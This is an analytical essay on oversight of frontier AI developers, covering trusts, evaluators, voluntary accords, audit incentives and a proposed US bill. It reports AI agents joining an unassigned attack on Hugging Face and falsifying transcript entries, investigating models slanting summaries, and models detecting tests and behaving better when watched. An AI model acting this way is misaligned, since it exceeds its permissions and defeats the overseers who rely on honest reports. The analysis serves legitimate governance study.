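Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees in October 2026. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. Ben Bernanke used to head the US central bank, and Stubbs helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

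None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Still, a former central banker or a leader of large scientific projects has had plenty of practice testing specialists' judgement. Whether they can do so at Anthropic depends on what evidence they receive, and the public knows very little about that.

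Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust works under provisions Anthropic has not disclosed. According to loops, neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a separate voting agreement was public on 7 October. The voting agreement might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in a certain way. loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of its public offering, but wanted it to do so sooner. Trustees whose information and instructions are secret cannot meet Raz's requirement that people be able to know that an authority knows better.

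The rules on money are stronger. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they cannot sell the trust's share or profit from it. They serve one-year terms, and under Anthropic's published rule the trustees elect new members. A trustee who displeases the company's managers therefore depends on the other trustees for another term, not directly on the managers.

The company can still offer a trustee benefits other than shares, such as a job. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn reports nothing improper about the move. But other trustees now know that they could get a senior job at the company, and a required waiting period between the two roles would make such a job less tempting.

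Directors appointed by the trust may also own shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds rights to 9,410 shares. NPR values each founder's stake of about 240 million shares at more than $20 billion, which would make Hastings's shares worth very roughly $800,000. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he established has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. That purchase would give him a reason to want the price to rise, although he would not profit personally from money set aside for charity. Financial Express also lists a proposed $3 million purchase in connection with Christopher Liddell, who sits with Narasimhan on the board's safety and risk committee.

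Companies often pay directors in shares because shareholders want directors to care about the share price. But Anthropic's trust is supposed to appoint directors who will sometimes accept a lower share price. A rule that keeps trustees free of financial interests is therefore incomplete unless it also covers the directors, who make the decisions.

### Meta's Oversight Board and its advice to AI companies

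Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an Oversight Board in 2019 after several crises over what it allowed on its platforms. The board decides individual disputes about content and publishes its decisions with reasons. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it does not choose directors.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of Meta's Oversight Board, reports that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions. Meta has to obey when the Oversight Board orders it to leave a post up or take one down. The Oversight Board has also made more than 300 recommendations, which Meta may reject. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

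That percentage is hard to interpret. It combines full and partial adoption, and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway. If the rejected quarter included the recommendations that would have cost Meta the most, the Oversight Board would have less influence than the figure suggests. The binding decisions are better evidence that a company can limit its own power, though each applies to a particular dispute, not to how Meta runs its business.

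Yoshino and Lemos published their advice to AI companies in July 2026. They propose that a company's overseer should have, at a minimum:

- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
- members from around the world;
- published decisions with reasons;
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

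They also want the overseer to control its own membership and to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law as such a standard.

As sitting members of the Oversight Board, they have an interest in presenting it as a model for others, although they admit that it is far from perfect. Their criticisms of Anthropic's trust are easier to check. They call the trust innovative but object to its secrecy, its one-year terms and the shareholders' little-understood power to override it. The trustees would also struggle to meet the condition on global membership, since all four in office in October 2026 lead or have led American institutions.

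A deeper problem with copying the Oversight Board is that an AI company may be unable to undo its mistakes, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, usually without much difficulty. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that when a decision cannot be reversed, control exists only if someone can prevent it beforehand. If an AI company released a model that helped somebody attack a power grid, a well-argued ruling three months later would help prevent only later mistakes. An AI company's overseer would need to see test results before a release and have the power to hold it back, and Yoshino and Lemos do not explain how a body that publishes reasoned opinions could work that quickly. They do accept that such bodies can only add to legislation, which they consider necessary.

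### The six questions for each body

| Question | OpenAI, in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The company | The company, and trustees then elect new trustees | Meta |
| What did it know? | The results of its own tests | Health, defence policy, economics and physics, with little specialist knowledge of AI safety | Meta's content rules and human rights law |
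| What could it inspect? | The model itself | It gets notice of some actions, but its governing agreement was not public in early October 2026 | The content in dispute |
| Who could pay or dismiss its members? | OpenAI employs its safety staff | Trustees control new appointments, but founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust | Two members advise that no company should be able to withdraw funds or remove members over a decision |
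| Whom did it represent? | Shareholders and the public, as the company saw their interests | Humanity in general, through trustees the public did not choose | Users, who do not elect it |
| Was its decision binding? | Yes, on its own release | Yes in electing directors, no when it gives advice | Yes on individual posts, no on recommendations |

### Can a private body hold public authority?

Better rules could improve most of the answers in the table, but not the first, because each of these bodies gets its authority from a company that nobody elected. In the registration statement, Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors who buy shares on those terms have agreed to them. For everyone else, concluding that the founders should be in charge because they are well equipped is what Estlund calls the expert/boss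 fallacy.

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal distinguish three kinds of authority that private organisations can have. Epistemic authority comes from being trusted to judge what counts as knowledge, market authority from economic power, and moral authority from pursuing goals that most people consider good. AI companies have a great deal of epistemic and market authority, but neither gives them the right to make rules on behalf of others. Erman and Furendal argue that this right has to come from an election or from delegation by a body that voters have authorised.

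They call an organisation with this right a democratic agent. The International Committee of the Red Cross became one in a limited field when states gave it a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how governments apply the laws of war. A company invited to help write AI rules represents only itself. Erman and Furendal argue that even if it faithfully passed on citizens' concerns, its authority would not come from the right source.

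A company can instead be what Erman and Furendal call an agent of democracy, which strengthens values such as openness and accountability without deciding for the public. Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement would fit that description, and so do the Oversight Board's reasoned decisions. But Erman and Furendal warn that such commitments may be "ethics washing", a way to win customers' trust without changing much. They also think that portraying AI as too complex for ill-informed politicians helps companies gain influence over the rules.

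Their argument concerns global rules for AI, and it is less clear how far it applies to a company's decisions about its own products. Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's managers need no public mandate to hold back a model and so stop their own company from exposing other people to a risk. But if they release the model, they decide that people who never chose to use it should bear that risk. The lack of a mandate is therefore a stronger objection to approvals than to refusals, though patients waiting for a useful medical model might disagree.

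Governments could give a private overseer the authority it lacks by delegating a defined task to it, as states did with the Red Cross. They would then have good reason to insist on conditions like those of Yoshino and Lemos, and to take away the company's power to dissolve the overseer.

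## Outside evaluators of frontier models: evidence without the power to stop

Directors and managers of an AI company can hold back a model, but outsiders have to rely on their account of what they found in it. Outside evaluators, which are organisations other than the developer that test a model or examine the developer's safeguards, can give a second account. An auditor has the narrower job of checking a company against a stated standard and issuing a finding. Most outside work on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, is evaluation, because there is no agreed standard yet for an auditor to apply.

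METR, a nonprofit research group, studies what AI systems can do and how they behave. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release, publishes reports and gives away its testing software. British ministers set it up in November 2023 without legislation, as Tony Rost writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

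None of these organisations can give a developer an order. AISI sees unreleased models only because developers choose to provide them, and it cannot demand information, require changes or block a release.

### Five levels of access

What an evaluator can conclude depends on what the developer lets it see.

| Level of access | What an evaluator can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
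| Public interface | Whether the released version did something harmful in the test | Whether a refusal means that the model lacks the ability or that a filter blocked it |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do if its filters fail | Why it acts as it does, and whether it would act the same way outside a test |
| Internal reasoning records | What led up to an action, including any sign that the model had registered a rule before breaking it | Whether the records are complete and reflect what actually drove the action |
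| Internal documents and staff | How the developer trains, restricts and monitors the model | Whether daily practice matches the description |
| Placement inside the company | Whether safeguards work over weeks or months of use | Whatever the company still withholds |

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, most third-party evaluators have tested models through external interfaces before release. These tests miss a good deal, because a developer can use a model internally before any customer sees it. The danger then depends on what permissions the model has and who is monitoring it, and evaluators can't determine either by testing the model through an external interface.

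More access does not remove every limit on testing. Suppose that an evaluator has a version without safeguards, asks it 100 times to break into a test network, and sees it fail every time. If its true success rate were 3% and the attempts were independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be

0.97^100 = about 4.8%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the evaluator can therefore rule out only success rates above about 3%. A developer that then ran 10,000 copies could still expect as many as 300 successes. Rost points out more generally that evaluations can show a capability is present but cannot prove it is absent.

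### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR then called for outside investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to establish what happened, whether particular training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

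OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and was on contract to METR. The three had seven questions to answer, six of which resembled METR's own. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

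The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned remedies were adequate and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit's allegation may turn out to be wrong, but it concerns a question that METR's investigators had agreed not to answer.

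Within their scope, the investigators read messages that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The reasoning records mattered most because they showed agents joining the attack after noting that it was outside their assigned tasks, while the attack itself was visible from the outside.

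OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. For the first two visits, it gave them about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators' draft report listed the gaps in this material, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. Many transcripts had parts missing, and by the end the investigators estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board where most of the messages appeared. They had no power to demand any of this, but they could report what they were unable to conclude, and OpenAI expected the public to read that report.

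The outside evaluators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

### Using one of the models to investigate the incident

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model processes text. If the average were 5 million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, a person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need

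1,300 × 3,750,000 ÷ (250 × 60 × 2,000) = about 160 years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

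GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that its summaries often took the point of view of the agent under review, and they worried that this made the agents look better than they should. They found no case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have caught one. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small and obvious falsifications, but could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

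These admissions lower the confidence we should have in the report's account of why the agents acted as they did. The broad facts, such as the number of agents involved, are more reliable because the investigators could check them in more than one way. It would be unfair to hold the admissions against METR, since few official inquiries are as frank about their own weaknesses.

### Who paid and who edited

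METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, in line with its standard policy. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. This free use is a much weaker source of bias than a fee because it was useful only for the analysis. However, an evaluator without a developer's goodwill would have needed about $400,000 to do the same work.

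OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. As a safeguard, METR stated at the front of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can use this statement to judge whether the redactions matter, but they still have to trust METR's view of what was important.

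Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI did not pay their salaries, whereas Boeing paid the employees who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. A ban on fees would not remove this conflict of interest, because METR would still need companies to give it access in future.

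A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictions. The commenter wanted investigators to control their own text and to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash, and suggested that legislators require both after serious incidents.

### Employee-like access, as promised and as agreed

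In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. GovAI's paper, published on 21 September, recommended that developers start at once, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating serious problems.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks:

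- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
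- Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inner workings of models, will help to find faults during training. It will publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The terms restrict the assessors more than Altman's promise suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI and the assessors published most of these terms themselves.

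If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's rule on contact with employees resembles the one that made Boeing's delegated employees report back on their conversations with FAA engineers.

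OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and to have OpenAI confirm in a statement what they have learned informally. Some of the restrictions also have an obvious justification, because anyone who can copy the most valuable parts of a model is a security risk, whoever employs them.

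The critics are right about staff, but the access to material is a real advance. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI offers intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. In August, METR's investigators had to request almost everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches much the same verdict. He finds the assessors credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to a different, less demanding commitment.

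### The White House Accord

That commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is one page long. The National Law Review describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. The risks named include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
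2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company acts on them.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, no federal agency supervises it, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The signatories did not define independence, specify what an auditor must test or require anyone to publish the results. They did say that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

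The companies added dates to their commitments after meeting officials on 3 December, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company was to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by the end of 2026. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

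The accord's wording is weakest on technical controls, where it most needs to be strong. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the same statement. Under it, the companies would by the end of December announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor alignment, so the deadline applies to the plan, not the controls. The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to be audited against. They will also write those standards themselves.

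Even so, the accord improves on the earlier position of outside evaluators, when a company could leave a troubling report with the staff whose work it criticised. If the fourth layer works, directors will have read the findings and will find it harder to claim ignorance later, the way ministers did over Robodebt, though the accord does not oblige them to delay a release.

### What happens after a bad result

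Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, and previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta. She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation when she said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Those tools would have to include some way to make a company fix the problems that tests reveal.

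CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A company that has passed an assessment can point to it when something goes wrong, even if the assessors never examined the part that failed. The paper also warns of capture, where evaluators come to serve the companies they examine, and of "regulatory moats", rules so expensive to follow that they keep out smaller competitors. Because industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks, evaluators may also overlook harm to civil rights.

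Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators can influence developers without the power to stop them. METR's investigators got better data by writing down what was missing, and METR's report on Anthropic gave both critics and supporters of legislators something specific to argue about. Publication can put pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but this works best when complying is easy. Giving three investigators another thousand transcripts was a small concession for OpenAI compared with postponing a major model, and no outside evaluator has yet shown that it can get a model postponed when the developer objects.

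### Overseers who are less capable than the system

Even an evaluator with full access and legal power may be unable to oversee an AI system that is more capable than the people examining it. Oversight depends on somebody being able to judge the thing overseen, a condition Rost calls cognitive comparability. He points to AISI's findings that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. He also cites research in which models detected with nearly 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and reports that models adjust their behaviour when they detect this.

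A simple example shows how much this could distort a test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it detects a test, and it detects 80% of tests. An evaluator would then measure a rate of

(1 − 0.8) × 10% = 2%.

A body whose threshold for stopping the model was 5% would let it through. More tests of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. The example assumes the worst, since a model that detects a test may behave no differently, but the evaluator would need other evidence to know whether it does.

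This limits what the five levels of access can achieve. Rost distinguishes several kinds of opacity by their cause. If a company keeps a simple program secret, forcing disclosure solves the problem, and giving evaluators more access helps in the same way. But if the system itself responds to being examined, an evaluator may have all its training records and still not know how it will behave in use.

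An overseer can sometimes control a system without understanding it. Rost himself observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the system works inside, but the regulator still needs some grounds for giving the order. If it cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones, it will either stop too few or stop many that would have done good.

Checking a result can be much easier than producing it. An evaluator who could never break into a well-defended network can still see whether a model has done so. Similarly, nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without matching the skills of the engineers who built the plant. Rost doubts that this carries over to AI, where nobody can count capabilities. His doubt is justified when the task is to prove that a model lacks an ability or would behave well when nobody is testing it. But for many concrete harms, people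 can see the outcome even if they could not have caused it.

Evaluators can also use AI to examine AI. METR's experience suggests that this is already unavoidable, even though it is not yet reliable. Using models from a different developer than the one under investigation would help, although those models might share the same faults.

The objection is not a reason to leave the decision to the developer. OpenAI's engineers have no special ability to detect a model that behaves well only in tests, and their company has more to gain from believing the results. If nobody can judge a system, the decision about releasing it should take that uncertainty into account. How much uncertainty to accept is a question about values, on which neither the developer nor the evaluator has any particular authority.

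### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

Rost tried to find out whether oversight is already weaker where the AI is more capable. He rated six arrangements on six qualities that he drew from political theory:

- legitimacy: whether those who are bound by decisions get public reasons they could accept;
- accountability: whether an independent body can see what happens, demand an explanation and impose consequences;
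- corrigibility: whether someone outside has the authority to correct or halt the system;
- non-domination: whether affected people can effectively contest decisions;
- subsidiarity: whether decisions are made at the lowest level that can handle them;
- resilience: whether the arrangement survives the failure of one of its parts.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
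|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspection, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
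| UK AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The arrangements are ordered from the least capable AI to the most, except for nuclear inspection, which Rost included only as an analogy. The number of strained or failing ratings goes 3, 1, 3, 4, 6. Most of the apparent trend comes from the last row, the voluntary commitments. Without that row, the sequence is 3, 1, 3, 4, which Rost concedes would not support even a hypothesis.

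He also acknowledges that he was the only rater and had designed the framework himself, so another analyst might reasonably disagree, especially about the line between adequate and strained. He adds that six cases cannot separate the effect of capable AI from that of weak institutions. The FDA has regulated since 1906 and can recall products, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023 and have no outside enforcement. Either difference could explain the ratings.

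The corrigibility ratings are particularly debatable. The voluntary commitments score higher than AISI because developers can correct their own models, but that hardly counts as outside authority. Rost accepts that a reviewer might rate the commitments as failing too.

The comparison's individual judgements are more useful than its trend. AISI gets a failing grade on corrigibility because it has no power to stop a release, and more expertise would not change that. The FDA's strong grade comes partly from having such a power, which Parliament could give AISI by passing a law.

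### How outside evaluators answer the six questions

Developers authorise METR and Apollo by contract. AISI has a better claim to democratic authorisation, because elected ministers created it. But ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament, and they narrowed its work towards national security within 15 months. These organisations are more competent than most of the bodies that have real authority to make decisions about AI. They know how to test a model, and METR at least is willing to publish its mistakes.

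Outside evaluators can inspect only what developers permit. Developers cannot dismiss METR's researchers, but they can decline to invite them again. AISI also depends on developers' goodwill. Whether evaluators should also take fees, and who should license them, are separate questions.

Evaluators do not formally represent anyone. They may care a great deal about the public, but the public did not choose them and has little influence over what they examine. AISI's remit, for example, excludes bias and discrimination. The agreement with METR excluded the extent of the security breach, although Hugging Face and its users had good reason to ask about it.

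Outside evaluators' findings are not binding. If Apollo concluded after four months inside OpenAI that a model works covertly against its developers and that the safeguards would not detect this, OpenAI could still release the model.

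## Who pays and licenses the auditor: an Indian experiment and the FRONTIER Act

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and those that signed the White House Accord will do the same. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. This effect is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know what an honest audit would have found. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat learned this by sending a second team to repeat the auditors' work.

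### How plants bought clean reports

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996, after government inspections had apparently failed to enforce pollution limits. Each highly polluting plant hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

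The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Even so, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

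### What the researchers changed

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
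3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

The most accurate half of auditors then received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same:

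0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that anyone would check their work.

### Effects on reports and pollution

Auditors hired by the plants tended to report pollution just under the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were.

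Across all pollutants, 55.7% of the repeat readings at these plants met the limit, and the auditors' figure was 28.8 percentage points higher. The other 44.3% of readings were violations, so the auditors' reports concealed roughly

28.8 ÷ 44.3 = 65% of them.

Under the new rules, the gap shrank by 23.4 points, to 5.4, and the same calculation gives about 14%. Both percentages are approximate because they rest on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

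Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. This is the study's most persuasive finding because it means that more honest firms joining the experiment cannot explain the improvement.

The evidence that plants polluted less is weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, but a few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

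Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed what plants did mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

### Which part of the treatment worked?

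The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat checks, because the researchers introduced all three together. They had too few plants to test each one alone.

Pay for accuracy started a year later, and reported pollution at the assigned plants then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. Tentative evidence suggests the repeat checks also helped, since auditors hired by plants became more accurate when the colleges had recently checked one of their clients.

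Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still attract business, even with occasional checks. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe. A legislature that copied only one part should not expect the same results.

### How far pollution readings resemble judgements about AI

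A pollution reading is unusually easy to check because two teams can use the same equipment at the same outlet and compare the results with a numerical limit. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors, and that even in Gujarat the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors.

Some work on AI could be checked in the same way. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model can break into a network, or check whether a company followed its own procedure before a release. But it cannot measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If a fund paid evaluators to match a second estimate of that chance, it might reward them for guessing what other experts would write.

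The conflict of interest is at least as serious for AI. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to please a plant usually had to invent a number, but an AI evaluator could please a developer through a series of defensible judgements about uncertain evidence. Someone who repeated the evaluation would struggle to show that any one of those judgements was dishonest.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

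Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create licensed private companies called independent verification organisations. A developer's duties would depend on its size.

| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
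| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

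The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says the bill concentrates on a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). But a small company could train a dangerous model cheaply and never need a verifier.

### What a verifier would have to judge

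The annual auditor would check whether a developer follows its own plan. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the plan and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the developer's staff use.

Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

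This standard leaves a value judgement to private companies. The bill does not say how much benefit would justify a given chance of mass death, although the department could give more guidance in its rules. A developer could therefore hire whichever verifier gives more weight to the benefits, without anyone falsifying anything.

### Licences and conflict rules

The sponsors' June draft gave the job of licensing the verifiers to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives it to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

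Applicants would have to explain their methods, list their staff's qualifications and demonstrate independence from the AI industry. The under secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and require verifiers to report their funding sources. A verifier could lose its licence if it became less independent, departed from its plan in an important way, used obsolete methods or approved a model with inadequate safeguards.

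The bill would bar annual auditors and their clients from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar fees that depend on the audit's result. For verifiers, whose work is more important, it leaves such details to the under secretary. It would be simple to extend the ban on result-based fees to verifiers.

Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes a reason to be careful, so more depends on the threat of losing a licence, which did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

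### The bill compared with the Gujarat experiment

| | Gujarat's ordinary system | The experiment | FRONTIER Act, for licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers |
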